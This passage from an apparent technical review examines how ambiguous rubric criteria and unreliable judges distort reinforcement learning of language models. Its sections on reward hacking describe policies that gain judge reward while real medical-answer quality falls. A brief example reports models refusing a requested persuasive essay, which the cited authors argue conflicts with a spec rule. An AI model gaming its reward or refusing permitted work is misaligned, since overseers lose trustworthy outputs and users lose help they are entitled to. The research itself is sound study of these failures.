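The model ended training less accurate than it started only when 90% of the labels were wrong answers it had generated itself. Yang and colleagues attribute this resilience to skills that carry over between problems. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy on the mislabelled problems at first rose along with accuracy on the rest.

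The model's earlier training also affects how well it tolerates wrong labels. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast with corrupted labels as with clean ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After Rahman and colleagues gave a Llama model further pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, it improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

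These results may be a poor guide to how much ambiguity a model can tolerate. Wrong answers to different mathematics problems have little in common, so the skills a model learns from correct labels can outweigh them. But graders who read "left" as the viewer's left make the same mistake on every conflict case, and one rule explains all of these errors. Models can usually produce answers in either frame, so the wrong labels would nearly always be the more harmful kind. Ambiguity could therefore mislead a model at much lower rates than noise does, though the model would probably learn the wrong reading stably rather than collapse.

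### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare training runs of the same model that differ only in whether a criterion's frame is stated, or only in whether frame-dependent criteria are included, with several seeds for each condition. No such experiment appears to exist. The closest experiments either change something else along with the clarity of the target or don't involve training.

The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is another experiment by Zhu and Kang. They took 600 items from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate after training on the original items than after training on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang attribute such data errors partly to the ambiguity of natural language, but they corrected ambiguous items and plain mistakes together.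 The experiment does not show how much of the lost accuracy came from ambiguity, or whether any training run became unstable.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) varied the clarity of instructions when training reward models for a robot arm that carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The models learned from demonstrations, each paired with an incomplete instruction such as "Stay away" or "Table". In a second version, a language model compared each demonstration with the shortest path and filled in the missing words. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time on average over five rounds, and the researchers used the best round.

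With clarified instructions, all three learning methods became better at picking which of two movements matched a preference they had not trained on. However, the models trained with clarified instructions were also tested with them, so the improvement could come from an easier test question rather than better training. The models learned by imitating demonstrations, so no grader was penalising correct answers.

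*CLARIFY* (2025) trains on comparisons between robot movements and selects pairs that are easy to tell apart. With 1,000 comparisons, it scored 77.5 on a simulated dial-turning task, against 57.3 for a baseline. The reported spread was smaller than the baseline's in some settings and larger in others, so there is no clear gain in stability. The paper calls a pair ambiguous when the two movements are too similar to rank, which is closer to vagueness than to a missing frame.

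*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares clarified and unclarified instructions for agents that operate a computer. Clarification made success more consistent over repeated attempts. The agents were already trained, so the result shows that an unclear request can make behaviour vary between attempts even after training.

### Adding up the criteria

A model can also learn the wrong thing from a rubric because of how the rubric combines its criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, with a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 under criteria written for each question. But its score for appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. That score was based on physicians' criteria that the training did not use, which might include whether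 an emergency referral is stated clearly.

When the reward is a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can add as much to it as the decision to send a patient to hospital, and is much easier to get right. The researchers tested this incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. After training, the model replied to "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters that met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

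The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it. A stronger KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning. Fine-tuning on the same rubric data without reinforcement learning left appropriateness above its starting level, so the data alone did not cause the loss.

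This is strong evidence that a designer who sees appropriateness fall by 28 points should not assume that unclear wording is the cause. The fall also occurred in every seed, so it looks more like stable learning of a misspecified target than destabilised learning. But most of the loss remained under each new way of combining the criteria. Grouping may also make the criteria clearer, because the judge reads several together before giving one verdict, and each may help to show what the others mean. The control therefore weakens the case that ambiguity caused the fall, but doesn't rule it out.

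*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. Even when the judge used in training was accurate, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually accurate, concise and relevant. That study did not vary how any criterion was framed either. Separating the explanations would take two runs, one that rewrites only the criteria and one that changes only the sum.

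### What the training curves look like

Someone watching a run sees the training reward at every step, but usually sees accuracy under a trusted check only at intervals. The two curves together can suggest a cause:

| Likely cause | Training reward | Accuracy under a trusted check |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors with J above zero | rises, often to a ceiling below 1 | rises slowly |
| One fixed wrong reading | rises towards 1 | rises on ordinary items and falls on conflict cases |
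| Evenly split readings | stays near 0.5 on conflict cases | drifts on conflict cases, perhaps differently in each run |
| Memorised answers | reaches its maximum early | improves little |
| Errors that the policy can exploit | keeps rising | levels off or falls |

The reward may barely move during a collapse. In Rad and colleagues' run with a J of −0.1, the error rates imply that the average reward rose only from about 0.59 to 0.60 as accuracy fell from 12.8% to 0.2%. A high reward isn't evidence of stable training either. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on average when trained on wrong labels than on right ones, because the wrong labels were mistakes it already tended to make. With the wrong labels, its average accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then fell, and its answers to competition problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 with the right labels.

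A model that reaches its maximum reward quickly may be memorising its training problems. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on only eight problems, a Llama model reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and by then had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. A Qwen model trained for mathematics took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. In another experiment, they rewarded a Qwen model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its science scores improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

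When a judge is exploitable, the reward it gives and the model's measured performance diverge gradually. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy graded by GPT-4o-mini was still gaining reward at the end of training, but its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The share of the judge's newly credited medical criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

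Slow learning and stable learning of the wrong reading can produce the same reward curve. In the earlier example, where 40% of items are conflict cases and graders use the intended reading only 30% of the time, the average reward climbs from 0.5 to 0.88 while the policy becomes wrong on every conflict case. If graders used the intended reading 70% of the time, the reward curve would be the same, but the policy would become right on every item. The designer needs some conflict cases labelled under the intended reading to tell which is happening.

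## How to find ambiguous criteria before training

A model learning the wrong reading of a criterion can produce the same reward curve as one slowly learning the right reading, so it is better to find ambiguous criteria before training. A designer can list a criterion's possible readings, check whether graders agree once each reading is stated, let raters mark every verdict they find acceptable, have a judge grade the same output several times, and compare different judges. The first three checks take people's time, while the last two are mostly automatic. A designer with thousands of criteria might therefore run the automatic checks on all of them and keep the manual checks for criteria that the automatic ones flag or that carry a lot of weight.

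### Listing the readings

The designer first asks what information a grader would need that the criterion leaves out, such as whose viewpoint applies, who the reader is or how much of the file the instruction covers. Each plausible answer gives an admissible reading. The designer then looks for outputs that would pass under one reading and fail under another. If two readings would lead to the same verdict on every realistic output, the difference between them doesn't matter for training.

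Four outputs are enough to test two readings. For "remove the comments", they could be:

| What the model does | If the instruction covers the function | If it covers the file |
|---|---|---|
| cleans only the function | pass | fail |
| deletes every comment in the file | fail | pass |
| cleans the function, in a file with no other comments | pass | pass |
| deletes nothing | fail | fail |

The first two outputs are conflict cases and show which reading a grader uses. The last two are controls. A grader who gets the controls wrong is making ordinary mistakes, so their verdicts on the conflict cases are weak evidence of how they read the instruction.

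*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar rule to build AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 sentence pairs for natural language inference. The researchers recorded an ambiguity only if it changed whether one sentence followed from the other, because listing every reading of a sentence can be hopeless. In one collection of parsed sentences, 5% had at least 650,000 possible analyses.

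This check takes little effort for a single criterion, but it misses any reading that nobody thinks of. For most of AmbiEnt, two linguistics students annotated each pair independently. One of the researchers then reviewed their work and could add readings that both had missed. Language models can help, but they need supervision. In 2023, crowdworkers accepted only 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out the readings, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

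Newer models suggest many more possible ambiguities, but a lot of them are false alarms. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, gave GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 whole specifications for 5G mobile networks and asked them to find cases that the text left unsettled. Of the 530 findings, 46% were genuine. Another 35% were choices that the standard leaves open on purpose, which the models mistook for faults. In one case, a model called a process underspecified while quoting the clause that leaves it to the network operator. Criteria can also leave things open on purpose. "The email mentions the due date" allows the date to appear anywhere in the email, and the designer may not care where.

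Dang and colleagues got better results by asking narrower questions. Their tool, SpecLens, has a model consider what triggers each step of a procedure, what the step does, what order the steps come in and whether the procedure must eventually finish. Each search starts afresh, because showing a model its earlier findings made it look for similar ones. The tool stops after two consecutive searches in which at least 80% of the findings are duplicates. A designer could similarly ask separate questions about viewpoint, audience, time and scope. Dang and colleagues could not measure what share of the ambiguities the tool missed, because nobody knows how many the specifications contain.

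### Stating each reading

Once the designer has a list of possible readings, graders can judge the same outputs again under different versions of the criterion, each with one reading written in. If the missing frame caused their disagreement, they should now agree on each version, and their verdicts on the conflict cases should flip between versions.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ambiguous pairs from AmbiEnt. Nine crowdworkers first labelled each pair in the usual way, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They then saw three candidate readings of the ambiguous sentence and said which were possible. Usually two were real and the third was a decoy, made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Finally, they labelled the pair again with each candidate in place of the ambiguous sentence.

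The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between workers (kappa) was 0.12 for the original pairs and 0.67 once the readings were stated. In the first sentence of one pair, it is March and a couple plan to schedule their wedding for "next December". In the second, they plan to schedule it for next year. Three workers said the first sentence implied the second, four said the two contradicted each other and two said neither. All nine said the first implied the second when "next December" was replaced with "December next year", and that the two contradicted each other when it was replaced with "the coming December".

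The rise may slightly overstate how well the method works. All of these pairs were known to be ambiguous, and the workers had just seen the readings side by side, which probably made the differences clearer. Graders who see only one version of a criterion may agree less.

A high overall kappa can hide disagreement on the conflict cases, so it's important to calculate kappa separately for them. Suppose that graders pick a reading at random on the 10% of items that are conflict cases, that they agree on everything else, and that half of all verdicts are passes. Two graders then agree on 95% of items, and kappa is 0.9 overall but zero on the conflict cases.

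The main cost is extra labelling. In the AmbiEnt experiment, each worker gave one label to the original pair, three opinions about the candidate readings and three more labels, so nine workers gave 63 answers per pair. A designer can save money by testing only a few conflict cases for each criterion.

Agreement alone can't reveal a reading that every grader already shares. If they all take "left" to mean the viewer's left, kappa is high both before and after the criterion is clarified. But if their verdicts on the original criterion match those on a version that says "the viewer's left", the designer knows which reading they default to and can decide whether it is the right one.

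Disagreement can also remain after the designer states a reading, if the criterion is vague or the graders have different tastes.

### Letting raters mark every acceptable verdict

A rater who can see both readings usually has to choose one verdict, which doesn't show that they also saw the other reading. In the AmbiEnt experiment, workers accepted 96.7% of the real readings as possible, even though they had disagreed widely when each gave a single label.

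Suppose ten raters judge whether an email is polite, and six say yes. All ten might think either verdict is reasonable, and six happened to choose yes. Or six might think only yes is right, while four think only no is right. Both cases produce the same recorded votes. In the first case, each rater knows that the answer depends on missing information. In the second, the raters either assumed different readers for the email without noticing or have different tastes.

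Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition "rating indeterminacy". They recommend letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable, which produces a "response set". The first version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that forced choices lose information even if raters never make mistakes. In general, a single choice shows everything a rater would accept only if every possible response set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding an option such as "either is reasonable".

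Forced choices can also lead a designer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose that 40 of 100 emails are clearly polite, 20 are clearly curt and 40 are ambiguous. When people have to choose, they call the ambiguous emails polite. Judge X sorts the emails into the same three groups as people do, but when it has to choose, it calls the ambiguous ones curt. Judge Y calls every email polite. On forced choices, X agrees with people on 60 emails and Y on 80, so Y looks better even though it never identifies a curt email. On response sets, X matches people on all 100 emails, while Y still gets the 20 curt ones wrong.

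The example is invented, but Guerdan and colleagues found that the effect can be large. They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. That was the largest gap, so the gap on a typical task may be much smaller.

Response sets require more thought from each rater but may require fewer raters. In simulations for the first version of the paper, one rating per item, with options covering every response set, was as useful for choosing a judge as three forced choices. Increasing the number of ratings from one to three helped more than changing the measure of agreement.

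This check depends on raters noticing the other reading. Someone who has only thought of "left" as the viewer's left will confidently mark one verdict. Raters can also accept too much. Workers in the AmbiEnt experiment accepted 46.7% of the decoys, although some of those were probably faithful paraphrases. Including a few outputs that fail on every reading would show whether a rater is accepting everything.

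### Repeating each verdict

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that automatic judges' scores for the same text varied between runs and were almost arbitrary in the worst case. If a judge's scores on a criterion keep changing for the same text, the criterion may be ambiguous, and it is a poor source of reward whatever the cause.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, turned this into a filter for rubrics. During training, a judge checks each of the policy's answers against each criterion several times. Let a be the probability that the judge passes a particular answer. The variance of the verdicts then has two parts:

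variance of verdicts = variance of a between answers + average of a(1 − a) within answers

The first part reflects consistent differences between answers, which the model should learn from during training. The second reflects the judge's inconsistency when it grades the same answer more than once.

One verdict per answer can't separate variance between answers from variance within them, which is variation in repeated verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a judge passes half of a large group of emails, and let a be the probability that it passes a given email. If it always passes the same half and fails the rest, a is 1 for half of the emails and 0 for the others, and all of the variance, 0.25, is between answers. If it tosses a coin for every verdict, a is always 0.5 and all of the variance, again 0.25, is within answers. A single round of verdicts looks the same in both cases, but five rounds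 would tell the two judges apart. The consistent judge gives every email the same verdict five times, while the coin-tosser does that for only about 6% of emails.

Yin and colleagues use φ for the share of the variance that lies between answers. It also equals the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. Averaging K verdicts leaves the variance between answers unchanged but divides the variance within answers by K, so the reliability of the average is

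reliability = φ / [φ + (1 − φ)/K] = Kφ / [1 + (K − 1)φ]

If φ is 0.2, reliability with one verdict is 0.20, so 80% of the variation in that criterion's scores comes from the judge's inconsistency. Five verdicts raise reliability to (5 × 0.2) / (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1/1.8, or 0.56. Seven raise it only to 0.64, because each additional verdict helps less.

The filter works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the judge gives five verdicts on each answer for every criterion.
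2. For each criterion, a statistical model estimates the probability that reliability is at least 0.5. With five verdicts, this is the same as φ being at least 1/6.
3. The filter removes the criterion if that probability is below 0.55. It removes it for all 16 answers, so that the comparison between them stays fair.
4. Training uses the average verdicts on the remaining criteria, with their original relative weights.

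The filter uses a statistical model because 16 answers are too few to measure the two variances accurately. The model treats the answers' pass probabilities as draws from a beta distribution. Before any verdicts are included, its assumptions imply a 48% chance that a criterion is reliable enough. The filter keeps a criterion if there is too little evidence to judge it or if its weight is at least 8 points, positive or negative. Without the weight rule, the filter might delete an important medical warning because it is hard for the judge to assess.

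When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, more than 40% of the criteria across prompts were unstable. They counted a criterion as unstable if the judge gave conflicting verdicts on more than about a quarter of the answers, or on fewer if its verdicts were closely split.

The researchers compared their method with an unfiltered version of the Rubrics as Rewards method. On five test sets covering medicine, finance, law and other professional fields, filtering raised the average score from 30.6% to 33.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The unfiltered version also averaged several verdicts, so the gain seems to come from removing criteria rather than averaging.

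The same model supplied the rewards and graded these tests, so its biases could explain the results. A blind comparison by experts makes that explanation less likely. The experts preferred the filtered Qwen3-4B's answer on 72 of 100 HealthBench questions and the unfiltered model's on 9. On finance and law questions, they preferred the filtered model's answer 79 times and the unfiltered model's 18 times.

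It mattered which criteria the filter removed. These are Qwen3-4B's scores on HealthBench:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.2% |
| Random removal of the same share of criteria | 43.1% |
| Filter with a threshold of 0.40 | 46.7% |
| Filter with a threshold of 0.55 | 49.7% |
| Filter with a threshold of 0.70 | 44.6% |

The lowest threshold removed only 1.6% of criteria, while the highest removed 26% and did more harm than good. The useful range is narrow, so anyone using the method with another judge or rubric should probably retest the threshold.

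On a sample of finance and law items, the judge's verdicts matched experts' labels on 72% of items without the filter and 96% with it, counting items that both the filter and the experts dropped as matches. The share of items on which the judge and the experts gave opposite verdicts fell from 28% to 2%. But the filter dropped only about 15% of the items, and dropping items can't correct the verdicts on those that remain, so some other difference between the two conditions must have contributed to the improvement.

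A designer might use greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks the most likely next word, to make verdicts more consistent. Yin and colleagues found that this did make verdicts steadier, but it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with a judge that sampled its words and reasoned at length. If a judge would pass an email in six runs out of ten, greedy decoding may make it pass the email every time, which hides the uncertainty about the criterion without reducing it.

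This check requires five times as many verdicts, because judging each of 16 answers five times makes 80 verdicts per criterion instead of 16. The calls can run in parallel, and training with Yin and colleagues' method took less than 3% longer than training without the filter, but they ran the judge on a separate server with 16 graphics processors. Going from five verdicts to seven required 40% more calls and changed scores by at most 0.54 percentage points. To audit criteria before training, a designer could have the untrained policy answer a sample of prompts. The result may not hold throughout training, because later answers might be easier or harder to judge.

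Verdict stability also depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues had three models grade the same 100 finance and law answers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave an answer the same total score every time in 76% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 62% and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in 40%. An unstable verdict therefore doesn't prove that the criterion is ambiguous. To find the cause, the designer can state each reading in turn and have the judge grade several times under it. If the verdicts become stable, the criterion probably didn't specify which reading to use. Otherwise, the judge may be too weak for the task or the criterion may be vague.

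### Comparing judges and models

If two judges have each settled on a different reading of a criterion, comparing their verdicts will reveal it, but running each judge repeatedly will not. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three model judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, and asked whether 5,000 responses complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or unclear, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%.

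On average, two of these judges agreed about 72% of the time. Judges who each flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 52% of the time, so Fleiss' kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42.

The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules, not to oversights. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 judged the response compliant because it listed many other topics and contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet thought that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. The rule doesn't specify whether an omission can count as inaccurate. Another user wanted a relative's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang. Claude 4 Sonnet relied on a rule that lets users transform their own material, while Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on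 one that lets the assistant push back when a request goes against the user's interests.

In the second example, a different rule supports each judge's verdict. To resolve the conflict, the specification would have to state which rule takes priority, because clarifying one word would not be enough.

Zhang and colleagues also generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other and compared the answers of 12 models. A judge scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and the researchers used the spread of the scores for each request to measure disagreement. Models from different companies may disagree because they have different rules, so the most informative comparison is among OpenAI's five models, which share a specification.

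On requests where those five models disagreed most, the judges found, by majority vote, that all five had broken the Model Spec 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases as signs of a problem in the specification, because five very different answers ought to include at least one that complies. That is plausible, and the examples they examined included both contradictory and ambiguous rules. But some cases could be failures by the models, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

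Comparing models can also miss problems when the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, so a search for disagreement would have skipped this request. Zhang and colleagues argue that the refusals conflict with a rule in the Model Spec about presenting any point of view.

### Comparing implementations

In software, a designer can compare what programs do instead of relying on judges' opinions. Dang and colleagues did this for 5G specifications, where equipment from different companies has to work together. They describe a protocol as a machine that moves from one state to another when it receives a message. The specification should give exactly one next state for every message that can arrive. They call it a gap if the specification gives no next state, and a fork if it allows two or more.

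To fix a gap, someone has to write the missing rule. To fix a fork, they have to narrow the wording until it allows only one behaviour, or let the two sides explicitly choose between the behaviours. Criteria for language models can have the same faults. A coding rubric has a gap if it has no rule for what to do when an instruction can't be carried out, while the instruction "remove the comments" is a fork because it allows more than one behaviour.

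For each suspected ambiguity, SpecLens lists two to four behaviours that the text allows. A conventional program then checks whether these behaviours would differ in what the equipment accepts, the state it ends up in or the messages it sends, and sets aside the cases where they would not. Experts accepted 185 of 197 findings from one version of the tool.

The researchers also tested two independently written programs that implement the standards, OpenAirInterface and srsRAN. The programs behaved differently in 60 of the cases SpecLens had found using three different language models. In one case, a valid command to release a device's data session contained an out-of-date identifier. One program released a single session, and the other cut off the device's whole connection.

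A designer could test a coding task in a similar way by giving the instruction to several programmers or agents and running their solutions on the same inputs. If competent solutions behave differently, the hidden test should not penalise either behaviour until someone has checked whether the surrounding code settles the question. Reviewers made this kind of check in OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks. The method requires producing and comparing several solutions per task. It also misses an ambiguity if every solver makes the same assumption, which is likely when they are copies of one model.

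### When everyone uses the wrong reading

The most serious problem to miss is a judge that misreads a criterion the same way every time. Its verdicts are consistent, so having it grade the same response again doesn't reveal the error. Comparing it with other judges doesn't help either if they share the misreading.

A small extension of the two-reading model shows how well such a judge can score. Suppose that half of the answers to a conflict case are good, and that for each verdict the judge uses the intended reading with probability q. Good answers pass with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q, so the variance between answers is (2q − 1)²/4. The total variance is 1/4. Since J is 2q − 1,

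φ = J²

Squaring removes the minus sign, so a judge that is usually wrong looks as reliable as one that is usually right:

| How often the judge uses the intended reading | J | φ | Reliability with five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% of the time | +0.6 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| never | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With enough evidence, a filter like the one in *RAR²* would remove the criterion in the middle row and keep the other four, including the two that would train the policy in the wrong direction. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula measures whether a verdict is reproducible, not whether it is correct.

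*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found that judges grading the Thai bar examination converged on one reading of a question that the rules had left open. Three trained examiners and 26 language models scored the same 15 essays out of 10. Everyone received the question, the official grading rules, the model answer and the candidate's essay.

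The rules give 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. They don't cover essays that reach the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case. Three of the essays did this, and one examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. General strictness doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the first examiner averaged 5.5 points on the other 12 essays, not far below the others' 6.1 and 6.3.

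None of the 26 models reproduced the stricter reading. On the three disputed essays, the average scores of 22 models fell in or near the range that the two more lenient examiners had used. Three models were in between, and only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner. The pattern held across companies, model sizes and prices. Three leading models explained their scores, and every explanation for the disputed essays mentioned the missing section, so the models hadn't simply overlooked it.

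The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.77 for the three leading models and 0.36 for the examiners. This gap came entirely from the models agreeing about a question that the rules had left open, so it isn't evidence that they were better graders. On the two questions without a dispute, alpha was 0.75 for both groups.

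The study is small, and only one examiner held the minority reading, which affected three essays. But it shows why adding more judges may not help. If the Bar Council had intended the stricter reading, a panel of 26 models would have confidently rewarded the omission.

Filtering criteria by agreement between judges has the same weakness. Dropping every criterion on which judges disagree removes many that would produce a noisy reward, but keeps those that all the judges misread. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing the judge that agrees best with a panel of people can make the problem worse, because a judge that used the minority reading would score lower and not be chosen. The designer might then take the chosen judge's consistency as evidence that the rubric was clear.

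The best safeguard is to have the person who decides what the criterion means label the conflict cases, since a majority vote would only reproduce the graders' default reading. A handful of labels is enough to catch a judge that always uses the wrong reading, because it will get nearly all of them wrong. Measuring q takes more, since even 20 independent conflict cases leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

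### Matching the pattern to the cause

Several of these patterns look alike until the designer adds the missing context. Adding it should settle disagreements that arose because it was missing, but disagreements about a vague concept often remain. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives "stereotype" as an example of such a concept.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
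| Graders split on conflict cases but agree once the reading is stated | missing frame | choose a reading and write it into the criterion |
| Graders still split on borderline cases after the reading is stated | vagueness | set a threshold or use a graded score |
| Graders make scattered mistakes, even on the controls | label noise | improve the instructions and collect more labels |
| Graders know the reader and the context but still prefer different answers | differences in taste | decide whose preferences count, or stop treating one answer as wrong |
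| Most raters mark both verdicts as acceptable | missing frame, or a choice left open on purpose | ask the designer whether the choice matters, and penalise neither answer until then |
| One judge changes its verdict on the same answer | missing frame, vagueness or a weak judge | state each reading and repeat the verdicts |
| Each judge is steady, but the judges disagree | different fixed readings, or rules that conflict | compare their explanations, then clarify the wording or say which rule takes priority |
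| Competent solutions to a coding task behave differently | a gap or a fork | check the surrounding code, then add a rule or narrow the wording |
| Judges agree with each other but not with the designer's labels on conflict cases | a shared wrong reading | state the intended reading and test again, without relying on extra judges |
| Judges agree with the designer's labels, but the outputs that pass are not what the designer wants | misspecified target | change what the criterion measures |

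## How to rewrite a criterion so that its meaning is fixed

After choosing one reading of an ambiguous criterion, the designer has to write that reading down. If only the frame is missing, the designer can name it. If the prompt already shows what the user wants, the designer can restate that intent and rewrite the criterion to match. If the prompt is so open that nobody could say what a good answer must contain, the designer may have to change the prompt.

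| Repair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| name the frame | "The bag is left of the man" | "The bag is on the man's own left" |
| restate the intent | "The response teaches common Spanish words" | "The response suggests practice for someone who already reads economics articles in Spanish" |
| change the prompt | "Explain how can I do machine learning trading" | a trader's model does well on past data but loses money in live trading, and the user asks for the likeliest flaw |

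The first two rows are illustrations, and the third shortens a real case.

### Naming the frame

*Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing* (Guo, Wu et al., 2026) trains an image-language model to grade edited pictures. The model receives the original picture, the edited picture, the instruction and about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the background has kept its layout. It answers the questions, then scores the edit from 0 to 10.

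The grader's prompt requires it to "strictly determine left and right based on the person's orientation" when it evaluates a pose. For relative positions, the left of an object facing the camera is on the viewer's right. A question such as "Is the man raising his left hand?" therefore has one answer, even if the hand is on the right of the picture. The model that selected the grader's training examples had a similar rule, and it did not count an object as moved if the shift was less than 10% of the picture's size.

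The grader then learned from about 10,000 human comparisons of edited pictures. Guo and colleagues list the annotators' main criteria as instruction fidelity and image quality, and mention no rule about left and right. If some annotators took "left" to mean the viewer's left, this stage could have made the grader follow the written rule less reliably.

Training the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext with this grader raised its overall benchmark score from 5.77 to 6.24 out of 10. The researchers did not test the grader without its frame rules, so we don't know how much of the gain came from those rules.

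A consistent frame can also be the wrong one. "His left hand" nearly always means the man's own left, but "put the bag to the left of the man" usually doesn't. In the photograph captions that Liu and colleagues analysed, most uses of "left" and "right" followed the viewer's frame, even when the caption mentioned a person.

Designers can also name the frame in the prompt. In *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a grader for images generated from text descriptions. One description of a beach includes the words "From the viewer's perspective" before it places sunglasses at one corner of a towel and sandals at another. The image generator and the grader both receive this text. But most of the descriptions in the paper have no such phrase. One places a lamp to the left of a sofa without specifying whose left. The researchers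 did not measure the phrase's effect.

### Restating the intent

To avoid criteria that take a request too literally, Mehta and colleagues have rubric writers read several models' responses to a prompt before writing any criteria. The writers then state in their own words what the user wants and why, and write criteria to fit that statement. For the user who summarised an economics article in Spanish, a list of beginner's vocabulary would no longer earn credit.

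The authors also test each criterion on the judge:

1. The author grades a reference response by hand and checks that the judge agrees.
2. If the judge disagrees, the author looks for ambiguity in the wording and revises it.
3. The author edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too.

This is how they repaired the alliteration criterion that had failed the phrase "his heart". The new version specified repeated stressed consonant sounds at the start of words, and the judge then gave the right verdict in both directions.

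After training on about 900 prompts with such rubrics, Qwen3-4B met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. Mehta and colleagues did a single run and did not train a second model on literal criteria, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from restating the intent.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises criteria during training. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. A response can meet the criterion "considers the patient's location" just by remarking that guidelines differ between regions. The revised criterion is "asks for the patient's location", which a judge can check by looking for a question.

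After each stage of training, a language model uses the policy's recent answers to rewrite one unclear or mismatched criterion. The new wording must bring the judge's verdicts closer to a reference panel's on a separate set of answers, and a second review must confirm that the requirement has not changed. For example, changing "considers location" to "asks for location" narrows the requirement. An answer that gave the schedule for every region would meet the first wording but fail the second. Whether it should fail depends on what the criterion's author meant.

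The revisions had mixed effects in tests. Qwen3-4B scored 13.0 for accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, the hardest part of HealthBench, after training with the full method. When Fan and Yoon froze both the wording and the weights of the criteria, the model scored 3.2 points lower. Freezing only the wording lowered the score more than freezing only the weights, but the reverse was true on a test about dental X-rays.

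Fan and Yoon also trained a new model from the start on the final, revised rubric. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary training with an unrevised rubric. This is evidence that clearer wording is not the main benefit of the revisions. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they follow the policy's mistakes as those mistakes change. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

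Better wording can't make up for a judge that gives credit too easily. Fan and Yoon took answers that had met a criterion and deleted everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the edited answers credit 82% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 70% of the time. Their own judge therefore separately scores whether the answer meets the requirement, whether the necessary content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and uses the lowest of the three scores.

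### Changing the prompt

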